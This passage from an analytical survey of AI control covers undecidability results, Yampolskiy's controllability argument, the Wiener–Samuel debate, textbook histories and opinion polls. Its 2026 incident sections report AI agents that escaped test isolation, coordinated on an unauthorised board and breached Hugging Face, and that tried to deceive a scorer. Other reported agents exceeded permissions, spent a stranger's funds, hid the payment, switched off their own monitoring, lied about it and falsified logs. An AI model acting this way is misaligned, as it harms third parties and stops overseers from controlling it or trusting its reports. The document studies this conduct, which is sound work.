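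The problem returns with agents, which run a network repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest subtracting a growing time penalty from the system's reward, so that continuing eventually brings less reward than stopping. The counter is the better safeguard, because the penalty works only if the system actually pursues that reward. Neither would undo harm the agent had already done or stop a copy it had started on another computer.

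Guaranteeing that a program stops is also not enough to make its safety decidable. A program can take a number n, run some other program T for n steps, and print a dangerous message only if T has finished by then. This program always stops, but it prints the message for some n exactly when T halts, so deciding whether it is safe for every n would solve the halting problem. The proposal therefore also has to limit the size of the inputs, as Melo and colleagues do in their neural network example.

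Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle check a single fixed, finite system, but denies that this is enough for a machine that rewrites itself. He cites a 1950 theorem by the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true of all finite systems. He also proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety.

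This is a good argument against certifying a self-modifying machine once and then leaving it alone. But the machine's owners could require a check before each new version runs, and keep the old version whenever the new one fails. They would not need to know in advance which changes will pass. Progress might be slow, and the machine might become unable to improve at all, but its owners would keep control as long as it could not get around the check.

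*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. It argues this from Turing's theorem and from Gödel's, which shows that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. But undecidability shows only that no general test can identify every aligned system. A system can be aligned even if nobody can prove it, just as Goldbach's program may be harmless. The paper recommends letting AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. Its experiments measured how easily contrarian agents changed other language models' stated opinions in debates on ten ethical topics, which does not test the mathematical claim.

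### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Roman Yampolskiy, who had argued that advanced AI cannot be fully explained, tried to establish a broader conclusion that does not depend on the halting problem. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he complained that researchers were working on how to control advanced AI though no one had shown that it could be controlled. He defined the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He then distinguished four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

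- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

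His central argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Every way of controlling an AI system is one of these four kinds.
2. Safe explicit control is impossible, because some orders cannot be obeyed without being disobeyed.
3. Delegated control is not human control, because the machine decides.
4. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and each gives up some control for safety or some safety for control.
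5. People therefore cannot have complete control and complete safety together.

A single car could combine the kinds of control that the first step treats as alternatives. It could choose a rest stop when the passenger's order is vague, stop on the hard shoulder if he insists, and have a brake pedal that always works. Yampolskiy does consider one combination, a human merged with a machine, but he expects the slow human part to become useless and disappear.

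In the second step, he imagines giving an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He modelled this on the sentence "This sentence is false". The example shows that no machine can obey every order someone can put into words. This is also true of a lift, so the paradox has nothing to do with intelligence. People could still have control in the ordinary sense, which is the ability to direct, correct or stop a system. For example, a car that ignores the word "Disobey!" could still stop whenever its passenger asks. Engineers can also avoid the paradox by limiting which orders a machine accepts, as the buttons in a lift do.

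The example of the car that stops on the motorway supports the same step better. A machine that follows orders literally will do harm when the orders are careless or malicious, and Yampolskiy stresses that humans are not safe either. He argues that if an AI resists malicious people, the rest of us lose control of it too. But an AI could obey some people and refuse others, just as a bank vault opens only for certain people. Deciding who should be able to give the orders is a hard political problem, though it does not make control impossible.

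### Protected but not in charge

The third step is the most convincing. Yampolskiy compares people under a benevolent superintelligence to babies, who are far better off with parents than without them but are not in charge. Butler had objected in 1863 to machines being supreme, however kindly they treated people, and Yampolskiy agrees that being treated well is not the same as being in control. He applies this to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Yampolskiy argues that these improved people would not be us, and that the machine would be serving them at our expense.

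This shows that people could give up control without being attacked, but not that they must. He tries to show that they must by arguing that a superintelligent adviser would have different values from ours, since otherwise it would be of little use. This is a mistake, because advisers are often useful for what they know. For example, a patient wants a doctor who wants him to get well and knows more medicine than he does.

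In the fourth step, Yampolskiy concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He writes that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that such a system might be very beneficial and present "only a limited degree of risk". Elsewhere in the paper, he insists that where humanity's survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". If a limited risk is acceptable, the fifth step is true but does not justify despair. If no risk to humanity is acceptable, many things besides AI would fail his test, including nuclear weapons and research on dangerous viruses.

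He supports the argument with a separate proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence. He reasons that anyone who could predict all its decisions would be as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This still allows people to predict some things about its behavior. A beginner cannot foresee a chess program's moves but can be almost certain that it will win and that it will not move a bishop like a knight. To control a machine, people mainly need to know the limits on what it will do.

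Yampolskiy also collects impossibility theorems from a dozen other fields, and writes that if the control problem could be solved, several of them would be wrong. One is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system based on ranked preferences can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Countries still hold elections, because an imperfect voting system can be good enough. Another is the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to counter. People could not answer each of a superintelligence's possible plans with a separate one, but cutting off the power would counter many plans at once, if the machine could not prevent it.

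### Arbitrary programs again

Yampolskiy recognized the weakness that CSER later pointed out, that the containment proof covers only arbitrary programs. He also quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who had written that "we would be toast" if we had to control a powerful machine handed to us as a finished black box. Russell thought that, fortunately, people can design the machine themselves. Yampolskiy agreed in theory but thought this was unlikely to matter in practice.

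He supported this with an estimate. A leading machine learning conference had about 10,000 participants, of whom perhaps 100 attended its workshop on safety. If each of those 100 was ten times as productive as other researchers, their share of the field's work would be

(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9,900) ≈ 9%

He concluded that there was about a 91% chance that people would have to deal with an arbitrary AI. Attendance at a workshop is weak evidence of who will build the first very capable system, and some of the leading companies now employ large safety teams. The bigger problem is that a system whose makers neglected safety is one particular program, not an arbitrary one. It may well be dangerous, but other people can study it, restrict it or refuse to run it, and Rice's theorem applies to it no more than to a carefully made system.

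Melo and colleagues list Yampolskiy's paper among earlier undecidability results and argue, much as Russell does, that engineers should build systems from parts they can verify. A later journal version of Yampolskiy's paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, has the more modest subtitle *An Analysis of Limitations* but still concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He defended the claim again in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

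In a 2023 survey of impossibility results, Yampolskiy and the Croatian computer scientist Mario Brcic found that some of the theorems were too specific or relied on hidden assumptions that limit their use. They concluded that the logical results rule out a 100% guarantee of security. Russell and CSER can accept that conclusion, since neither promised such a guarantee. They disagree with Yampolskiy about how much danger would remain, which none of these theorems quantifies.

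## Whether people can keep control in practice

If nobody can guarantee that an advanced machine is safe, the danger depends on what the machine does and how well people respond. Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program learned to beat him, disagreed in *Science* in 1960 about whether people could keep control in practice. The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far on which of them was right.

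### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine that learns can outdo the people who built it, by methods they did not foresee.
2. It pursues the purpose they put into it, which may not be the one they meant.
3. It may act too fast for them to understand and correct it before the damage is done.
4. People should therefore not start such a machine unless they are sure that its purpose is what they really want.

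Wiener illustrated the danger with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. A boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns. The broom does exactly what he ordered, but he forgot to say how much water he wanted. Wiener's modern example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. This could happen even if the factory were not especially fast, because the owner had enough time in those six months to check the warehouse.

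His most serious example was a machine that learns from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Suppose a game awards two points for each enemy city destroyed and deducts one for each city lost. A war that destroys 30 enemy cities and costs 50 of one's own scores

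2 × 30 − 50 = 10

Staying at peace scores 0, so a machine that plays this game well will choose war. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener warned that such a computer could "win the war technically and destroy everything". He wanted computers to show commanders what would happen if they pressed the button, and when not to press it.

### Samuel's refutation

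Samuel published his reply four months after Wiener's article. In its central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who denied this must believe in magic or think human will is an illusion.

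This does not answer the fable, because the broom can drown the boy without having a will. Samuel's phrase about intentions specified in advance even leaves room for Wiener's point, since people can specify something other than what they want, and his subsidiary intentions leave more. A program told to win at checkers may derive the aim of trapping its opponent's pieces, which is harmless in a game. A machine that can act outside the game may derive aims that its programmer would have forbidden if he had thought of them. Those aims are the programmer's intentions only if the word covers everything that follows from his instructions.

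Samuel (1981) returned to the subject in comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani about an earlier paper of Wiener's. He called that paper level-headed and contrasted it with the "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in Wiener's later work. He considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and thought that people who followed Wiener were doing civilisation a disservice by blaming the computer for man's failings.

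But Wiener and Samuel had once agreed about whether machines have a will. In the paper Samuel praised, Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel still thought this true in 1981. Wiener's 1960 article is consistent with that view, because a machine that faithfully pursues a badly chosen purpose embodies its makers' stupidity.

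The absence of the disaster Wiener feared doesn't show that his warning was unnecessary, though by 1981 Samuel could point to two decades without one. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack after a test scenario got into the live system. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. They could check because nobody had given the computers authority to fire, which was the kind of restraint Wiener had asked for.

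### Docile machines

Wiener compared the problem of control to slavery. An owner wants a slave intelligent enough to help and subservient enough to obey, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have directed his master's actions.

The philosopher could do this without rebelling. If his master cannot judge his advice and always takes it, the slave makes the decisions. A master who accepts every recommendation from a machine has also stopped deciding, even if the machine has no wishes of its own and so lacks a slave's motive for misleading him. In the 1964 interview, Wiener said that if people let machines get the better of them, it would be suicide and not assassination, and he blamed this danger on laziness and cowardice.

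Turing had expected much the same outcome. In 1951 he said that people would at some stage "have to expect the machines to take control" (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity (Good, 1966). He argued that because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, which could design still better ones. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

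Gizmodo points out that writers who quote this passage often leave out the condition. They also omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early. So he wanted the machine built soon, and he expected it to explain how to use it safely.

Good's condition that the machine be docile is hard to check. People would ask the machine how to control it because they could not work it out themselves, and a machine that was not docile might give advice that sounded just as helpful. Good's idea works best where an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a mathematical proof, because people could then benefit from the machine's intelligence without trusting it.

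### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. The test measured how well the models could find and exploit flaws in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but many of them got around both restrictions.

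OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to analyse it.

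Each agent was supposed to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon found a shortcut to the flags. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the flags, so the attack did not improve their scores.

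This supports Wiener's second premise. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at finding flaws, but the agents pursued a passing score and were also wrong about how to get one. In Samuel's terms, attacking Hugging Face was a subsidiary intention. But Samuel assumed that a machine derives such intentions by rules its programmer has specified, and nobody had written the rules by which these agents chose their methods. Training had shaped those choices, and it sometimes rewarded the wrong thing. OpenAI found that an agent in an earlier training run had received a high reward for copying a hidden answer.

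Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical." Another stopped after noting that its task did not cover the real Hugging Face, but continued when a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The refusals suggest that training had taught the models some limits, but hundreds of other agents continued.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

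### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. It announced this on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents meanwhile turned to OpenAI's systems, where they set off a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI's staff began stopping the test and linked it to the attack on Hugging Face the next day. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and it later kept its largest planned training run on hold for several weeks.

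People had little time to respond once the attack had begun. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the average rate of the July attack, agents would take almost 150 more actions in that time.

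But OpenAI had had weeks to prevent it. A team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an earlier run of the same test, and the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Engineers took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found. But the people leading the response did not realise how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July.

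Wiener's argument from delay therefore explains only part of the failure. Like the owner of the bottle factory, OpenAI had time to act but did not know what was happening. The company was not running its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning on this test. It has since calculated that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

### Faulty tests and exceeded instructions

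A test can cause harm because people set it up badly, which Samuel would have called a human failing, or because a model goes beyond its instructions. If engineers tell an agent to break into a practice network but accidentally connect it to a real one, the agent may do exactly what they asked, and the remedy is to check the connections. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations, and it attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests.

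Better connections alone would not have prevented four incidents from June that OpenAI reported in October, described in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată* (2026). An agent looking for public information downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables and did not tell its testers. Another took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first blocked its request. A third used the internet without permission and continued after it had finished its task. The fourth needed funds and spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that this was only test currency, but that the agent left the payment out of its report.

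The Hugging Face case belongs partly in both groups. People had mistakenly set impossible tasks and left a way out of the test environment, but nobody had instructed the agents to attack another company.

In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. Two more incidents occurred in early October during ordinary programming work. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent, told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, later treated this instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent removed a program's connection to a monitoring system to make the program match an existing version, then falsely told the user it had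 not done so.

The first agent behaved much like the enchanted broom, taking an order far beyond what the person who gave it intended. Taking an order too literally does not explain the second agent's false statement. OpenAI says it cannot yet satisfactorily explain why agents weaken their own monitoring.

By 1 October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). On 16 November, California sued the company for public nuisance and unfair competition. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state claims OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public list had contained 19 incidents a month earlier, though the two counts may use different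 definitions. The company replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have reported unauthorised hacking by their systems.

### Control by ordinary means

Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, told *U.S. News* in 1964 that trying to stop computer technology was like trying to keep a river from the sea. He thought people should build dams to control the flow. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can control it as they have controlled other powerful technologies. Engineers can limit what a system can reach, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down, none of which requires the machine to have exactly the right purpose.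 Laws and the market give companies reasons to take these measures.

They also answer the fear that machines will take orders too literally. A system has to prove itself in less important decisions before people trust it with important ones, and a system without common sense would fail at that stage.

Events in 2026 support this view considerably. Hugging Face stopped the intruders before it knew where they came from. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. GPT-6.1 Astra failed in testing and was never released to the public, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. According to Inc. Russia (2026), OpenAI has also begun letting METR and three other outside groups examine its internal systems, although it can still withhold material.

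But their argument relies on tests to catch dangerous systems before release, and the July attack caused harm during a test. OpenAI also didn't discover three of the four June incidents until August or September, and nobody knows how many other incidents remain undiscovered. Even if failures became a hundred times rarer, a company that runs enough agents may still have many.

Companies cannot employ enough people to read every run, so they use models to check other models. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures (cases of models behaving against their makers' aims), which gives some hope that Good's condition can be met for present systems. People need an independent way to test such repairs before relying on them, and automated checkers have sometimes failed. The model that graded the answers about hospital beds did not consistently flag the unauthorised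 access, and on 6 October another model assigned to check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about them. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents in the July attack had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined.

Experts disagree about how much ordinary engineering can achieve as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents. An outside investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The July agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, but the investigators found the attack very complex, and their data did not capture all of it. More capable agents might reveal less about their plans.

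Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest if AI spreads slowly enough for companies, courts and governments to learn from each failure. Wiener pointed out that trouble arises whenever two systems that must work together run at very different speeds. He applied this to a machine and its operator, and to a person who takes part in something much slower, such as political history or the development of science. The same trouble can arise between an AI industry that releases new models every few months and governments that take years to pass a law.

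## How textbooks, historians and the public have judged the objections

Weizenbaum published his warnings when computers could do very little, and the first histories and surveys of AI mostly tried to answer him. His reputation and Wiener's have risen since then because machines now do some of what the two men feared. Far fewer writers have defended the claim that it would be wrong to build certain machines even if they worked.

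### Histories written by insiders

Margaret Boden's *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* came out in 1977, a year after Weizenbaum's book, and its last chapter discussed the social significance of AI. Boden shared Weizenbaum's fear of a mechanical picture of man but thought AI could help counter that picture.

Pamela McCorduck, an American writer who had interviewed many of the field's founders, published her history *Machines Who Think* in 1979. Chapter 13, "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?", discusses Weizenbaum's book and the replies to it. He had said no computer should be a judge. McCorduck answered on behalf of women and minorities that she would rather take her chances with "an impartial computer". Her reply is strong because it compares the machine with the judges people actually faced rather than with wise ones. But it assumes the computer would be impartial. In 2018 Reuters reported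 that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting program that had learned from old applications to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

McCorduck later quarrelled with Weizenbaum in print. In 1983 she and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum published *The Fifth Generation*, which urged the United States to match Japan's investment in AI. Weizenbaum attacked it in a review. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he insisted that the book deserved the review, that "no other factors were needed", and that he would probably not recognise McCorduck on the street. Her history, which she reissued with an afterword in 2004, is therefore an account of him by one of his opponents.

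Nils Nilsson of Stanford had worked on AI for fifty years when he wrote his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010). He discusses the ethical critics in section 24.1.4, "But Should We?", which is part of a chapter called "Speed Bumps" that also covers the combinatorial explosion and the loss of research funding. Some of these critics want to reserve teaching, counselling and judging for people. Others oppose the use of AI in war and surveillance, fear unemployment, or think computers will dehumanise people.

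Nilsson took the argument from experience to imply that someone raised in America should not judge cases in Japan either. His comparison exposes a weakness in the argument, because an American could become a good judge in Japan after living there for thirty years. But the American would be building on a human life, which a robot lacks, and Weizenbaum ridiculed the idea of giving a robot a childhood to make up for that.

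Nilsson believed that Weizenbaum, whatever he said, really thought machines could never judge with compassion and wisdom. If they could, Nilsson asked, "why shouldn't they?" Apart from antisocial uses such as war, he thought the real danger was using machines before they were competent. He thus treated a moral objection as advice about when to use machines, as Kuipers had done in 1976. This reading fits Weizenbaum's remark that people ought not "now" to give computers tasks that demand wisdom. It fits less well with another sentence Nilsson quotes, in which Weizenbaum rules out certain tasks "independent of whether computers can be made to do them".

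The physician and essayist Lewis Thomas is harder to interpret this way. In a column in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, he imagined people building machines smarter than themselves, which would then take over, perhaps for human betterment. This struck him as "wrong in a deep sense, maybe even evil". Like Butler, he objected to the machines' supremacy itself. Nilsson quotes Thomas without answering him directly. A few pages later, Nilsson denies that it would be "evil" to build a machine that matches the human brain. He calls this a great scientific feat that researchers should attempt even at some risk to their reputations. But being a great scientific feat does not settle whether something should be built, as the atomic bomb shows.

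Nilsson had more sympathy for the historian Theodore Roszak, who feared that people would redefine the mind as something a machine can imitate, and so accept a lower standard of thinking. Nilsson agreed that people might give computers tasks requiring thought before the computers were ready for them. But he rejected Roszak's view that computers could never equal the mind, because he knew of no credible evidence that the brain is not a kind of machine.

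### What the standard textbook added and dropped

Many students first meet these objections in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the field's most widely used textbook. Its four editions cover the risks as follows:

| Edition | Place in the book | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Section 27.3, "What If We Do Succeed?" | General questions about the effects of success |
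| 2003 | Section 26.3 | Lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, loss of the sense of being unique, loss of privacy, loss of accountability, the end of the human race |
| 2010 | Section 26.3 | The same list, with "undesirable ends" in place of privacy |
| 2020 | Section 27.3 | Autonomous weapons, surveillance and privacy, bias, trust and transparency, the future of work, robot rights, safety |

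Weizenbaum worried that people would lose their "sense of being unique". The second and third editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook described this as the fear that AI will make people think of themselves as automata. Russell and Norvig answered that this idea goes back at least to *L'Homme Machine*, which the French doctor Julien Offray de La Mettrie published in the 1740s, and that humanity had survived earlier blows to its pride from Copernicus and Darwin. That does not answer Weizenbaum, who was disturbed that people were welcoming this new blow instead of resisting it. The fourth edition no longer lists the loss of uniqueness as a separate risk.

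His warning that speech recognition would lead to mass wiretapping fared better. The 2010 edition said he had been partly right but had not foreseen how terrorism would change the amount of surveillance people accept. The 2020 edition says the threat has become real.

Wiener's problem of the badly chosen purpose gained the most prominence. In 2010 Russell and Norvig listed it among several sources of risk, in a section near the end of their textbook. In 2020 they introduced it in the first chapter as the "value alignment problem", and wrote that building machines to pursue a fixed goal is probably the wrong approach in the long run. Russell had published his own book on this danger a year earlier, so the change may reflect his convictions more than a consensus in the field.

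### A lone dissenter or one of many

In the familiar story, ELIZA's users shocked Weizenbaum into becoming a critic, and he was then alone in his criticism. Nilsson reports the first part as something "some say", and Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) repeats it.

Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, disputes the picture of Weizenbaum as a lone prophet. At a symposium in 1965, before the public had reacted to ELIZA, Weizenbaum was already calling computers potentially dangerous and telling his colleagues to learn to say "I will not do this". His letters to Lewis Mumford show that he belonged to a wider group of social critics. Mumford read the whole manuscript of *Computer Power and Human Reason* and persuaded him that a warning humanists had been giving for ages would carry more weight from a scientist. Weizenbaum was delighted when McCarthy accused him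 of having learned his style from Mumford.

The same letters show how isolated Weizenbaum felt within computer science. In March 1976 he told Mumford that many colleagues had thanked him for the book but had never voiced such concerns in public. Three years later, the collection *The Computer Age* followed his chapter with two rebuttals, which it did for no other contributor. Loeb therefore describes him as lonely in his role as a critic, even though there were others. Only Weizenbaum's side of the correspondence survives, so it is harder to know how Mumford saw him.

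### A dated book or a prescient one

The Swiss historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) argues in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged Badly") that Weizenbaum's book was already out of date when the Apple II went on sale in 1977. Weizenbaum wrote about "the computer" as if the only kind were the large machines that armies and corporations used. But Alan Kay of Xerox had already described a notebook-sized computer for children in 1972, and he and Adele Goldberg later had 250 children test simple ways of using computers.

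This is a fair criticism of what Weizenbaum thought computers were for, but it is less damaging to his view of who would control them. The largest AI models run in data centres owned by a few companies, and most people use them by connecting to somebody else's machine, much as an earlier generation used mainframes.

Sarasin also finds Weizenbaum's surprise at ELIZA's users a little artificial, since he had built the program to create an illusion. *The Limits of Computation*, a 2023 essay by David Berry, quotes evidence that supports the suspicion. In 1962 Weizenbaum had written that anyone who makes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people, and had proposed a measure of success:

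success = percentage of observers fooled × time before they catch on

This measure assumes that people can stop being fooled. Weizenbaum's secretary was never fooled but still wanted privacy, so his surprise may well have been genuine.

Sarasin concedes that the basic warning, that artificial intelligence might overtake people with unforeseeable consequences, is still timely. Berry, writing after the release of ChatGPT, goes much further and calls Weizenbaum prescient. He thinks Weizenbaum saw that people would direct their natural empathy at machines, and that technologists could exploit this for profit. Berry adds that a chat window hides the human work behind it, including writing by people who never agreed to its use. He criticises the program, ELIZA, more than the book. It is named after Eliza Doolittle, the working-class woman in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak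 like a lady, and Berry thinks the name brought assumptions about women and class with it.

These complaints are about how companies make and sell chatbots, and someone who accepts them all could still welcome a chatbot made fairly. A company could answer some of them by paying the people whose writing it used and by renaming the program.

Ben Tarnoff, an American writer on technology, made a related case in *The Guardian* in July 2023, arguing that Weizenbaum's most fundamental heresy was to regard the computer revolution as a counter-revolution that strengthened the powerful. He thought Weizenbaum would have been less lonely in 2023, when researchers as different as Timnit Gebru and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both worked at Google, agreed that the technology could be toxic. They share Weizenbaum's alarm more than his reasoning. Gebru has written mainly about harms such as bias, and Hinton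 warns that people may lose control. A sufficiently fair and controllable machine would resolve both complaints but not Weizenbaum's objection to a computer psychotherapist.

The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* agrees with Weizenbaum that computers helped preserve old institutions that might otherwise have had to change, but judges that he "arguably" failed to awaken his colleagues' consciences. It attributes his obscurity to his attack on an industry certain of its heroic future. He is obscure mainly among English speakers. By 2020 the German translation of his book had reached its fifteenth edition, and a research institute in Berlin bears his name.

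German admiration for Weizenbaum also had limits. His friend Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, a computer scientist in East Berlin, tried and failed to get him an honorary doctorate from Humboldt University. At least one member of the committee mistook Weizenbaum's criticism of AI for general hostility to technology. In *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls Weizenbaum saying, "I'm not an AI critic, I'm a critic of society".

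That remark partly answers the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who had complained in 1980 that the danger came from global power structures rather than technology. Weizenbaum agreed about the cause, but his main remedy was for individual scientists to refuse, and Lem doubted that appeals to their consciences would change anything. Fuchs-Kittowski maintains that Weizenbaum's ethical premise still holds, and supports it by claiming that computers, including neural networks, create nothing fundamentally new. Nilsson had likewise read Weizenbaum as tying the moral premise to a claim about what machines can do.

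### What researchers say about going ahead

Researchers can believe their work is dangerous and still want it to continue. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and about 38% chose a faster one.

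The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 with 475 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. It asked more directly whether to halt research aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with roughly human abilities in all areas, until people can fully control such systems. About 70% opposed a halt. But 77% thought it more important to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to pursue general intelligence directly.

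People chose whether to respond, so the percentages may not represent the whole field. The proposed halt would have ended once full control was possible, so respondents could have supported it out of fear of the consequences. Their answers do not show whether they would object to a machine that people could control. The employees' letter of July 2026 is an even weaker measure of opinion, because many people who agree with a letter never sign it.

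### What the public would forbid

The public is more worried about AI than experts are. In Pew Research Center surveys conducted in 2024 and published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

Many people would support a ban. In January 2025 the polling company YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". That autumn, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. ControlAI and the institute both campaign for restrictions, and the American figure includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban. Some of those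 who want a permanent ban may simply doubt that anyone will ever prove superhuman AI safe.

Poll questions about particular tasks come closer to Weizenbaum's concern. When Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, about three quarters accepted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather. But 73% said it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults that August, 48% said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, and 24% said the government should be allowed to.

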